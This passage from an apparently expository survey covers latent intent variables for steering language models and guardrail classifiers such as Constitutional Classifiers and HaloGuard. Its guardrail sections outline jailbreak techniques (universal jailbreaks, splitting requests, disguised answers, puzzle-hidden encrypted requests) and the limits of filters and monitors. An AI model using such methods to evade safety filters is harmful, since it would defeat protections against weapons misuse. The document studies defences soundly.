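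Scores also varied a lot during training. In an earlier run of the larger model on 200 billion tokens, CommonsenseQA rose from 35.6 to 45.0 percent at half a bit but fell below the ordinary model's score at each of the other three thresholds. Averages over the last third of the longest run are steadier, with gains at half a bit of 4.4 points on CommonsenseQA, 2.9 on MMLU, 2.5 on MBPP, 1.6 on GSM8K and 1.1 on HumanEval+. The improvement looks real but modest, though Fleuret says it is unclear whether it will hold in very large models.

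The scores also don't show how much the large models rely on Z. Raising the threshold from a quarter of a bit to 2 bits let the encoder pass eight times as much information per token without penalty. Yet the average prediction loss, which was about 2, differed by only about 0.01 between thresholds, so the extra information hardly helped the decoder predict the text. Comparing random values of Z with a constant one, as in the robotics study, would test this reliance more directly, but Fleuret reports no similar test for the large models.

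### A decision variable without labels

Z is hard to use as a control signal because nobody knows what to set it to. The software draws the values at random, and they have no labels. For a 100-token reply, the telephone company would have to choose 1,600 bits without knowing which ones affect politeness, if any do. Training pushes the encoder to pass on whatever best helps the decoder predict the text, which may not include tone.

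To find useful settings, the company could run the encoder on a polite reply and reuse the resulting values for a new customer, or generate many replies and keep the values that produced the best ones. The results on artificial sequences suggest this might work, because reusing Z kept the letters in place, but each of those comparisons also reused the same prompt. Values that produce a polite answer about a bill might do something else in an answer about a broken line, and Fleuret didn't test either approach on real text. Even a setting that worked would, like a toggle, have only a measured rate of success.

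Other methods also fix a prefix or an intent before the model writes its response. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) adds a meaningless prefix, such as random characters, to each training example. After training, new random prefixes produce varied outputs. Like Z, these prefixes are unlabelled. Ahmed, Berdica and colleagues (2025) instead have the model first write its intent in words, as a summary or a few keywords, and then write a response that follows it. The telephone company could read and change this intent before the model writes the reply.

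## Intent variables added to a finished model: latent actions and latent strategies

The telephone company can't pretrain a new model just to get an intent variable, but it could add one to a model it already runs. AdaVAE and BigVAE did this so that users could encode a passage and generate a similar one. A newer method, CoLA, gives a model a small set of actions to choose from at every token, so that reinforcement learning has fewer options to search. The router-generator split, also newer, is meant to identify strategies that a trained model already uses and tie them to a value that someone could set.

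### CoLA's three parts

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many replies, a reward function scores them, and training makes the choices behind the high-scoring replies more likely. Usually each token counts as one choice, and Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens to choose from. *Controlling Large Language Model with Latent Actions* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of options to 64 by adding latent actions to Llama-3.1-8B. Its method, CoLA, has three parts.

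The first part infers the action from the text so far and the next token by picking one of 64 codes, each of which is a vector. Robotics researchers use the same idea to infer a robot's unrecorded actions from video.

The second part generates text given the action. It consists of Llama and two small added layers, which combine Llama's activations with the code's vector to produce the next-token distribution.

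The third part, a network called the policy, is used to choose the action. When CoLA writes a reply, there is no later text to look at, so the policy uses the text so far to give each of the 64 actions a probability. The software draws an action at random according to these probabilities, then takes the most probable token given that action. All the randomness therefore comes from the choice of action, and at most 64 different tokens can come next.

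Learned codes have their own form of collapse, in which the model uses only a few of them during training. This happened when Jia and colleagues used the standard method of matching activations to the nearest code. They avoided it by having the network score all 64 codes directly, picking one with some randomness, and penalizing choices concentrated on too few codes.

### Which weights change

CoLA's training has four stages:

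| Stage | Weights that change | Weights that stay frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the actions from 200 billion tokens of text | The part that infers actions, the added layers | Llama |
| Learn to choose actions, from 100 billion of those tokens | The policy | Everything else |
| Fine-tune for a task, with the policy supplying the actions | Llama | The added layers, the policy |
| Reinforcement learning | The policy | Llama, the added layers |

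The first two stages took about two weeks each on 32 graphics processors. Llama's weights stay frozen when the actions are first introduced but change in the third stage, which CoLA's results in mathematics depend on. The policy has about 2 billion weights, so the last stage trains less than a quarter as many weights as ordinary reinforcement learning on Llama.

### Diversity and mathematics

To measure diversity, Jia and colleagues had the models continue the same openings many times and took the inverse of the average similarity between the continuations. Picking CoLA's actions completely at random gave more varied text than ordinary sampling from Llama, and the variety increased as CoLA trained on more text. The comparison isn't quite fair, because random picks ignore the context while Llama's sampling follows its own probabilities. The measure also counts rambling text as varied. A separate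 scoring model gave higher scores to text from random actions than to text made of random tokens, but this is only weak evidence of quality.

The results on MATH500 have clearer baselines. The Llama baseline had the same fine-tuning data.

| Stage | Llama, correct (%) | CoLA, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 38.2 | 42.4 |
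| With tree search | 63.2 | 65.4 |
| With tree search that takes longer steps where the outcome seems predictable | 63.0 | 68.2 |

CoLA scores higher than Llama in every row, but its lead shrank from 5.0 points after fine-tuning to 4.2 after reinforcement learning, the stage that the small action set was supposed to help. The big jump in the last two rows comes mostly from the search, which tries many continuations and keeps the ones that a separate 72-billion-weight mathematics model scores highly, and which helped Llama almost as much. The latent actions do seem to help with the faster search, which raised CoLA's score by 2.8 points and did not improve Llama's.

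Fine-tuning works badly if the first part, rather than the policy, supplies the actions. CoLA then solved only 25.0 percent of the problems, far fewer than plain Llama. The first part has seen the next token, so its action reveals a lot about that token. With these actions, the average prediction loss on ordinary text is 0.45, compared with 1.77 for Llama, a difference of about 1.9 bits per token. When fine-tuned on a narrow set of mathematics solutions, the model apparently learns to rely on information it won't have when it generates text by itself. The Free Transformer failed similarly when its encoder could pass on too much information.

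Freezing the part of the model that writes reduces side effects. Jia and colleagues trained CoLA and a Llama baseline towards a style of reply, such as an academic one, without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. When asked for the longest river in Africa, CoLA named the Nile, while Llama wrote that, as a researcher, it would like to clarify what the user meant. Llama gave much the same answer to every request because the reward model happened to score it highly. In GPT-4's judgments across four styles, CoLA trained without the penalty beat CoLA trained with it 53 percent of the time, so dropping the penalty did no harm, but Llama without the penalty beat Llama with it only 3.5 percent of the time.

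However, adding the actions lowered the model's score on MathQA, another mathematics test. Before any fine-tuning, CoLA scored 34.2 percent and the original Llama scored 39.7 percent.

To see what the actions mean, Jia and colleagues collected the words that each one produces. One action produces many programming terms, such as "java" and "python". Another produces words about time and some names of people and places, and a third produces "give", "offering" and "guidance". These are groups of related words rather than intents for a whole reply. To get polite replies, the telephone company would have to write a reward for politeness and train the policy on it, because it couldn't pick an action for "polite". It would have to do the same for each new purpose.

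### The version for images

In *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions* (2026), Li, Lang and colleagues extended CoLA to models that take images as well as text. They added 128 actions to two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, with 3 and 7 billion weights.

Learning good actions takes a wide range of text, but text with matching images is scarce. If the actions are learned from text alone, the policy may rely too much on the words and neglect the picture. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small network, the projector, to predict what the activations for a text would have been if a suitable image had come with it. They first trained it on real pairs of images and texts. For text without images, a second network converted the prediction back, and training brought the result closer to the original activations.

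The tests covered role-play about a picture and personalized advice. An AI judge scored each reply relative to a reference reply. Averaged over both model sizes, four reinforcement learning algorithms and four test sets, latent actions scored 0.886 and ordinary token-level training scored 0.847. Latent actions scored higher in 29 of the 32 comparisons, tied in one and scored lower in two. They also produced more varied replies during training. With one of the algorithms, the average similarity between role-play replies to the same prompt was about 0.80, compared with 0.93 for token-level training.

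The same Qwen3 model, with the same instructions, supplied the reward during training and judged the results. Both methods had this advantage, so the comparison is fair, but we can't tell how much of the gain a person would notice.

Leaving out the text-only data lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's average from 0.893 to 0.865, and leaving out the projector lowered it to 0.880. Using 64, 128 or 256 actions made little difference, with all three averaging about 0.895. Replies took 13 percent longer to generate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what concepts the actions capture.

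### Splitting a trained model into a router and a generator

A CoLA action lasts for one token, but an intent for a whole reply needs a value that the software sets once, before the model starts writing. In July 2026, two researchers proposed a way to find such values in a finished model.

Their premise is that a trained model has several strategies mixed together. Asked to add 3, 7, 2 and 8, it may work from left to right:

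3+7=10; 10+2=12; 12+8=20

Or it may add in pairs:

3+7=10; 2+8=10; 10+10=20

The method splits the model's distribution over answers y to a problem x into two steps:

p(y | x) ≈ the average of g(y | x, z), with z drawn from r(z | x)

The router r takes the problem as input and outputs a distribution over strategies z, where z is a list of 64 numbers. The generator g generates the answer with z inserted as an extra position in its input. One copy of the original model, with a LoRA adapter, serves as both r and g. During training only, a second adapted copy, q, infers z from the problem and the finished answer. The original model stays frozen and generates the training answers, which have no strategy labels.

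### Why ordinary training leaves the strategy variable unused

The obvious way to train this is with the objective of a variational autoencoder. Written as a loss to minimize, it is

L = [average of −log g(y | x, z)] + β · KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ r(z | x))

The standard value of β is 1. AdaVAE's decoder could learn to ignore its latent value, but here the problem exists before training. The generator starts as a copy of the original model, so it already predicts that model's answers well, whatever z is. If q also ignores the answer and copies r, the penalty is zero.

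To see whether a useful z could do better, we can rewrite the loss:

L = H(Y | X) − (1 − β) · I(Y; Z | X) + gaps

H(Y | X) is the uncertainty in the original model's answers given the problem, and training can't change it. I(Y; Z | X) is the information z adds about the answer beyond what the problem provides. The gaps measure how far the router and the generator fall short of the best possible ones for q, and they can't be negative. When β = 1, the information term disappears, so the lowest possible loss is H(Y | X), which a model that ignores z has from the start. In the addition example, with two equally likely strategies, giving the generator the strategy lowers the prediction loss by log 2 and raises the penalty by the same amount.

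Lowering β encourages the model to pass information through the latent variable, but the objective doesn't specify what that information should be about, so it could be the length of the answer. In tests on models trained from random weights, the ordinary objective did poorly at β = 1, 0.1 and 0.01.

### More weight on the surprising tokens

The two strategies for adding 3, 7, 2 and 8 both begin with "3+7=10;". Then comes either "10" or "2", and that token gives the strategy away. Almost everything after it is routine. The remedy is to find such forks by measuring how much each token surprised the original model:

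bₜ = −log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The loss then gives more weight to tokens with a high bₜ. For an answer of T tokens with average surprise b̄, the weights are

wₜ = b̄ · bₜ^γ / (b₁^(γ+1) + … + b_T^(γ+1))

A larger γ concentrates the weight on fewer tokens. A second setting, α, mixes in some equal weighting, so that training doesn't neglect the routine tokens:

aₜ = α/T + (1 − α) · wₜ

The first term of the loss becomes

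R = (1/c) · average of the sum over t of aₜ · [−log g(yₜ | x, z, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

where c is the original model's average surprise over all answers. A generator that ignores z scores exactly 1 on average, so R is the fraction of the original loss that remains.

For example, a ten-token answer might have nine tokens with a surprise of 0.1 each and a fork with a surprise of 0.7, about that of a coin flip. With γ = 1 and α = 0, the formula gives the second row of this table. The third row uses inverse weights, which favor the least surprising tokens.

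| Weighting | Weight of each routine token | Weight of the fork | Fork's share of the loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.100 | 0.100 | 44 |
| By surprise | 0.028 | 0.193 | 84 |
| By inverse surprise | 0.160 | 0.023 | 10 |

Suppose z specifies which strategy the generator should use, and the surprise at the fork drops to 0.1. The loss then falls by 38 percent with equal weights and by 72 percent with weights based on surprise. Weighting by surprise therefore trains the model much more strongly to put the strategy into z.

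### Reusing a strategy on another problem

The experiment used six families of small tasks: adding four digits, sorting five numbers, finding a path on a grid, solving a linear equation, converting a number to another base, and adding two three-digit numbers. Each family has three strategies that reach the same answer by different steps. For sorting, they are bubble sort, insertion sort and merge sort. A program can identify the strategy from a solution.

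The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights on solutions that mixed the strategies evenly, then froze them. Linear probes could identify the strategy from the frozen models' activations, most easily where the strategy affects the steps being written, so the activations already contained this information before z was added.

They then measured fidelity, which is the share of answers that are still valid solutions by one of the known strategies. They also measured how often a latent value z leads to the same strategy on two problems from the same family. The software draws a z for one problem, solves that problem with it, and then reuses it on the other. If z made the model add 3, 7, 2 and 8 in pairs, it should also make the model add 4, 1, 6 and 5 in pairs. A generator that ignored z and chose among three strategies with equal probability would match a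 third of the time.

With the ordinary objective, fidelity was high but the strategies didn't carry over to different problems. Weighting tokens by surprise kept fidelity high and made the same z produce the same strategy across them, with both model sizes. Inverse weighting weakened this effect, so the gain depends on giving surprising tokens more weight and not just on weighting tokens unequally. Across all the training runs, strategies tended to carry over better when the surprise-weighted loss was lower.

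A generator that always used the same strategy would score perfectly on both measures. That probably didn't happen, because the training answers used every strategy and the latent values inferred from them formed separate clusters by strategy. Still, a count of how often each strategy appeared in the output would be useful.

The meaning of a latent value also depends on the task family. In a model covering all six families, the same region of values could represent unrelated strategies in sorting and base conversion. A linear classifier couldn't identify the strategy from z alone, but it could when also given the task family. The reuse test stays within a family, so it doesn't penalize this. If the telephone company found a value that made the assistant apologize before explaining a bill, it would have to check separately what that value did in a conversation about a broken line.

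### What the theorem covers

The researchers also prove when training will recover the intended strategies. For β below 1, they give each possible way of assigning latent values a score:

score = I(Y; Z | X) − A / (1 − β)

A is the cost of building a router and a generator for that assignment, including a penalty for complexity. If the assignment that matches the true strategies is better than every assignment at least a distance δ from them, then the best solution lies within δ of them.

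For example, take β = 0.5 and three equally likely strategies, which carry log 3, or 1.10, nats of information. If A is 0.1, the strategies score 0.90. An assignment that sorts answers by length, carries 1.30 nats and has an A of 0.3 scores only 0.70, so z encodes the strategies. If A were zero for both assignments, sorting by length would score higher, 1.30 to 1.10, and z would encode length.

A similar problem arises if the same label means "in pairs" for some sums and "left to right" for others. Inconsistent labels carry just as much information as consistent ones, so only a higher penalty can rule them out.

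These conditions are sufficient, but they are hard to check for a real network because A includes a theoretical stand-in for whatever makes one solution simpler to learn than another. The theorem also applies to the objective without surprise weighting, so it doesn't prove that the remedy works. The evidence for the remedy is the experiment on synthetic tasks, where the researchers had built in the strategies themselves. They describe the theory as preliminary and leave open whether the method works on open-ended reasoning.

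Customer service would be a harder test. The surprising token in an arithmetic problem often reveals the strategy, but in a reply to a customer it may just be a name or an amount of money. Weighting tokens by surprise could then make z encode those details and leave out the tone.

### A code compared with a statement in words

Suppose the method did work on ordinary text, and the company found a value of z that went with apologizing first in 95 percent of test replies. That value would be useful for steering, but it would be weaker evidence of what the model is about to do in a particular reply than a plan the model writes out in words, as in the work by Ahmed and colleagues.

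As with AdaVAE, finding out what z means requires comparing it with labelled outputs, and the comparison finds only what the labels cover. The strategies in the experiment were easy to recognize because a program could identify all of them. A value of z that also made the assistant more willing to read out login codes would look the same as one that didn't, unless someone tested for that. The meaning of a value can also change with the type of task, as it did between the six families.

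A latent value may not affect the output. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, studied two models that reason in vectors before they answer, and found that the vectors were often unnecessary for the prediction. They also note that such models are hard to monitor because the reasoning isn't in natural language. The reuse test is better evidence than a probe of whether a latent value affects the output, because it puts a chosen value into the generator and checks what comes out.

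A written plan can also mislead. The model might write "apologize, then explain the charge" and do neither, or the plan might leave out something that affects the reply. But an employee with no access to the model can spot a mismatch by comparing the plan with the reply.

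## Guardrail classifiers: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the limits of filtering

A company with millions of customers has to leave most of the checking of replies to software. Guardrail classifiers do this without changing the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, warns that a company that relies only on filters therefore risks severe harm when an attacker gets past them. Simple filters, such as lists of forbidden phrases, are cheap but easy to evade.

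The best-documented guardrails are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their main target is the universal jailbreak, a prompting strategy that gets past the safeguards for nearly every question about such weapons. An amateur would need many detailed, correct answers to make a weapon, so an attack that works on one question in ten is much less useful.

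### From written rules to classifiers

Anthropic published the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. It starts from a "constitution", a plain-English list of what the classifiers should block and allow (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The list for chemical weapons, for example, forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals but allows explanations of how batteries work.

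A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category on the list. Software then translates and rewords them, or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developers add harmless text from contractors and use all of it to fine-tune two language models as classifiers, one for input and one for output. To cover a new danger, they edit the list and generate new examples.

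Including examples generated from the allowed categories improved the classifiers' robustness by more than 40 percent. Some of these categories are surprising. Making counterfeit money, for example, counts as harmless because this classifier deals only with chemical weapons.

The input classifier examines the prompt. The output classifier works while Claude is writing. After each token t it produces a score sₜ, an estimate of the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the software stops the answer as soon as a score passes a threshold. One high score is enough, whatever comes later, so training gradually replaces the current score with the highest one so far:

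pₜ = (1 − ω) · sₜ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₜ)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. Once ω is 1, scores of 0.02, 0.7 and 0.1 give a prediction of 0.7 after the third token, not 0.1. Using the maximum from the start can make training unstable, because the classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring token.

A classifier of this kind can also react too late. In a test with 10,000 automated attacks, the system blocked 96.7 percent, but in about 1.2 percent of the attacks the user would already have seen harmful text. The telephone company would have to delay its replies by a few tokens, because a classifier that recognizes a six-digit login code only at the last digit has already let the first five through.

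### The tests of the 2025 system

In the 2025 tests, people attacked a prototype of the system, but the figures for refusals and added compute come from a later version.

To test the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours (90 percent confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody found a single method that produced all ten answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to show such a method, but its result was due to a software bug that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the response. The prototype was hardly usable because it refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai.

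The later version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed topics, and it covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it with automated attacks rather than human attackers. It lowered the attacks' success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's announcement of the system, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), describes the increase in refusals as not statistically significant. The classifiers also required 23.7 percent more computation. Nearly all of this came from the input classifier, because the average conversation had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output.

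Chemists face much higher refusal rates than average. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5 percent of the chemistry questions in the general knowledge test MMLU and 26 percent of those in the much harder GPQA. On chemistry questions from real users, Claude itself refused 3.6 percent, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 percent. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem seems to be that small models can't interpret difficult chemistry well.

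In February 2025 Anthropic put a model guarded by its Constitutional Classifiers online for a week and invited the public to attack it with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did after that, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A five-day test would have missed these failures. Anthropic points out that an automatic grader gave participants more feedback than a real attacker would get, and that the classifiers stayed the same all week.

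### The 2026 system: both sides of the conversation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found two general weaknesses in the earlier design. Attackers could split a request into pieces that each looked harmless, or have Claude disguise an answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the question. Classifiers that check inputs and outputs separately are poorly suited to detecting either. However, the disguises also make the model's answers worse. Two attacks of this kind lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74 percent to 49 and 32 percent.

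The new design therefore uses an exchange classifier, which assesses the answer together with the question. The telephone company would need one too, because a six-digit reply could be an order number or a login code, and often only the customer's question shows which.

The exchange classifier needed 50 percent more compute than the older pair because it used a larger model on the output. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues first placed a smaller classifier in front of it, which screens all traffic and passes on the suspicious cases, about 10 percent. Frequent false alarms are acceptable at this stage because they only trigger a closer look, not a refusal.

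### A probe as the first check

The production version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on Claude's activations. Claude computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion weights takes about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

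At each token, the probe produces a score z, which is positive when harm is more likely than not. One odd token could set off a false alarm, so training averages z over 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4 and the probe raises no alarm. The running system uses a moving average that gives recent tokens more weight.

Training has to deal with another difficulty, which is that the labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for that paragraph, although there is nothing wrong with it. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting each position t according to its averaged score z̄ₜ:

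wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / (sum of e^(z̄/τ) over all positions)

They set τ to 1. If the harmless paragraph scores −4 and the harmful part scores 2, the weights are 0.002 and 0.998, so scoring the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the probe's loss. In a harmless conversation, the same formula puts nearly all the weight on the most confident false alarm, which training then penalizes heavily.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, an exchange classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the conversation too. The final score combines both:

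z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

For example, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −4 give −0.7. The combination caught more attacks than either part alone or a pair of outside classifiers used together, probably because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On its own, the probe nearly matched the Haiku classifier against recorded attacks, but it raised more false alarms on harmless scientific requests.

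### What the tests found

In these tests, a high-risk weakness is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The first row of the table shows a 2025-type system, which Cunningham and colleagues built for comparison.

| System | High-risk weaknesses | Attempts | Weaknesses per thousand attempts | Ordinary traffic refused (%) |
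|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system. The one weakness took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

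The ranking is plausible, but it depends on small counts. If the first and last systems were equally weak, the last would still have at most one of their combined 14 weaknesses about 15 percent of the time by chance. The tests also differed in the model being guarded, the rewards and some of the questions. No one in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but outside experts did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

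The cost figures have several different baselines:

| Figure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 23.7 percent extra | The 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers, relative to running Claude 3.5 Sonnet without them |
| 3.5 percent of the cost | The final 2026 system, relative to the rebuilt 2025-type classifiers |
| About 40 times cheaper | The final system, relative to the exchange classifier alone |
| About 8 times cheaper | The final system, relative to the two-stage version without a probe |
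| About 1 percent extra | The final system, relative to running Claude Opus 4 |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers. The 23.7 and 1 percent figures for added compute are not directly comparable, because they refer to different Claude models that take different amounts of compute to run.

The 87 percent drop in refusals that Anthropic reports, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, compares two different measures. The 0.38 was an increase in refusals measured on 5,000 conversations, while the 0.05 is the share of all traffic that the new system flagged during a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the table, the new system refused only about a third less than the rebuilt 2025-type system, and more than both intermediate designs.

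### Ten million exchanges

At a rate of 0.05 percent, the system would block 5,000 of every ten million exchanges. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, which would examine about 550,000 exchanges and let 99 percent of them through. At a rate of 0.38 percent, the system would block 38,000 exchanges.

Most of the 5,000 are probably harmless. If 100 of the ten million exchanges seek help with a weapon, and the system catches every one, then 4,900 of the 5,000 blocked exchanges, or 98 percent, would still be mistakes. Almost any filter for a rare danger has this problem, because there are so many harmless messages that even a tiny error rate on them produces many errors.

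The mistakes also mainly affect people whose legitimate requests resemble harmful ones. For the telephone company, these might be customers who ask how to replace a lost login code. The company could tolerate a few thousand wrongly blocked messages if each customer could quickly reach a human, but much less easily if the filter blocked the same few customers every time.

### HaloGuard: a guardrail anyone can run

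Anthropic's classifiers protect Anthropic's own models, and other companies can't download them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a July report from the company Astroware AI, presents classifiers that are based on the same idea but that anyone can download and run. They come in two sizes, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion weights. Their constitution has 46 policies, 29 for harmful topics and 17 for harmless ones, which the developers divided into 2,940 subcategories.

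Each harmful subcategory has matching harmless examples with similar vocabulary and a different intent. For arson, these include questions about how investigators detect the use of an accelerant. Without such pairs, a classifier can do well in training by reacting to the word "accelerant". The developers also kept each pair together when they split the data, so they never tested the classifier on one half of a pair after training it on the other.

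Languages caused a similar problem. An early version was trained with translations of only the harmful prompts, so it learned to associate foreign scripts with harm. It rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. The released version was trained with both harmless and harmful examples in all 46 added languages.

On seven public tests, the smaller HaloGuard model wrongly flagged an average of 4.3 percent of harmless prompts and missed 9.5 percent of harmful ones. Its combined score for precision and coverage was higher than that of any other open guardrail compared, including one with 27 billion weights. The larger version lowered false alarms to 3.5 percent. These false alarm rates are hard to compare with Anthropic's 0.05 percent because the test sets contain many borderline prompts and HaloGuard covers far more topics. Its false alarm rate is probably much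 lower on ordinary traffic.

HaloGuard checks only the user's prompt, which limits its use for the telephone company. No check on the prompt could prevent a leak when a customer asks an innocent question about an old order and the reply quotes an email containing a login code.

### Filters that cannot exist

Better training data keeps improving these classifiers, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no filter could catch everything, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

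Ball and colleagues' main theorem is about filters on prompts. For any program that writes sufficiently varied harmless prompts, there exist a second program that writes harmful prompts and a model that obeys them, such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The condition on speed is realistic, because a filter that needed as much computation as the model would be expensive to run. They add that a filter as powerful as the model would itself need checking.

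The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the classic one, the solver must find the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Take n = 33, r = 2 and t = 10. Someone who doesn't know the primes starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder each time: 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16. The puzzle's maker knows that 33 = 3 × 11 and can divide the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by (3 − 1)(11 − 1) = 20. The remainder is 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Nobody knows a practical way to find the primes when they are hundreds of digits long. Extra computers don't help either, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Cryptographers have relied since 1996 on the assumption that no faster method exists.

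In the proof, the answer to such a puzzle is the key to an encrypted harmful request, which is hidden in a prompt that reads like ordinary text. A program that samples text chooses its words using random numbers, and encrypted text looks random to anyone without the key. If the program uses the puzzle and the encrypted request as its random numbers, it produces prompts that no fast filter can distinguish from harmless ones. The model recovers the numbers from the words, runs long enough to solve the puzzle, then decrypts the request and carries it out.

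Two further theorems drop the condition that the filter must be faster and only require it to run in polynomial time. But they assume the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key whose private counterpart it holds. These theorems rely on weaker assumptions, which underlie most modern encryption.

A companion theorem covers output filters. For every model, there is a second model with a similar running time whose outputs are harmful by some standard, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. This holds even if the filter sees the prompt and runs for longer than the model. The puzzle is now in the output, and it is so hard that only "nature" solves it, meaning the harm appears when somebody acts on the text. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that would quietly exclude certain customers.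 *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates this result in a more general framework.

### How far the theorems reach

Ball and colleagues concede that their models may behave in a contrived way. Their theorems show that some models have no adequate filter, but not that Claude is one of them. A model would look for puzzles in the word choices of its prompts only if someone built it to, or if training produced something similar by accident. In defence of contrived results, Ball and colleagues point out that experts considered a flaw in Ethereum contracts purely theoretical until thieves used it in 2016 to steal more than $60 million.

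The main theorem also doesn't cover output filtering. If the constructed model answered a hidden request in plain words, an exchange classifier could still recognize the answer. Only the companion theorem covers that stage, and it applies only to harm that nobody can recognize by reading. A company can, however, recognize a leaked login code by comparing every reply with its list of codes. Disguised codes, such as ones written out as words, are harder to detect, but detecting them is still much easier than solving a cryptographic puzzle.

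Most importantly, the theorems are about filters that can't see inside the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) calls this the most serious limitation of external guards, and the 2026 Anthropic system doesn't have it. Once the constructed model has decrypted a harmful request, the request must exist somewhere in its activations, where a probe might find it. Ball and colleagues' conclusion that safety can't come from filters outside the model may therefore not apply to a probe, which is at least partly inside.

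This means the theorems don't apply to the 2026 system, but it doesn't prove that the system works. Anthropic says that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than outputs, but that finding comes from tests on models not designed to fool a probe. A model built to hide its requests might also process them in a form absent from the probe's training data.

### Unwanted text made rare but not impossible

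A paper from July 2026 starts from training instead of cryptography. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, call a training method support-preserving if every output that was possible before is still possible afterwards. In symbols, with P as the model before training and P′ as the model after it:

if P(y | x) > 0, then P′(y | x) > 0

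Most safety training fits this description. A common idealized version multiplies each output's probability by e^(β·r), where r is the output's reward, and then rescales. With β = 1 and a reward of 0 for all other outputs, a reward of −10 lowers an output's probability from 1 percent to about one in two million. The factor is never zero, however low the reward. The first theorem of Dutt and colleagues follows almost immediately from this. It states that if a harmful output was possible before such training, some harmful output is possible after it. The definition excludes methods that set probabilities to zero, such as the masks in constrained decoding.

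They then argue that a filter that can query the model only a limited number of times still leaves the rate of harm above some positive minimum. This is too strong as stated, because a filter that always returns the same polite refusal makes no queries and causes no harm. The claim needs a further condition, such as requiring the filter to return one of the model's answers or to remain useful. The proofs are only sketches, and one of the bounds shrinks towards zero as the number of queries grows.

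In the experiments, filters pick one answer from up to 64 attempts, mostly by looking for suspicious keywords. With the simplest filter, the share of harmful answers from a small Llama model fell from 42 percent with one attempt to 28 percent with 16 and 26 percent with 64. For the largest model, it fell from 24 percent to 12 and then 9 percent. Dutt and colleagues describe this as levelling off above zero, although the largest model's share still fell by a quarter between 16 and 64 attempts.

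These numbers are weak evidence about the theorem. If each answer independently had a 0.42 probability of being harmful and the filter recognized harm perfectly, all 16 attempts would be harmful in about one case in a million. The remaining 28 percent must come from a filter that misjudges answers, or from prompts that nearly always produce a harmful one. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that they labelled harm with a keyword rule rather than human judges, and that their results don't set a minimum for other systems.

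The valid part of the argument supports Kim and colleagues' conclusion about formal rules, that a hard guarantee needs a step at run time. A guardrail is such a step, but it guarantees only that an answer stops once its score passes the threshold, and some harmful answers may never score that high. The bug in the 2025 prototype shows that even this narrow guarantee depends on working software.

### What a low measured rate is worth

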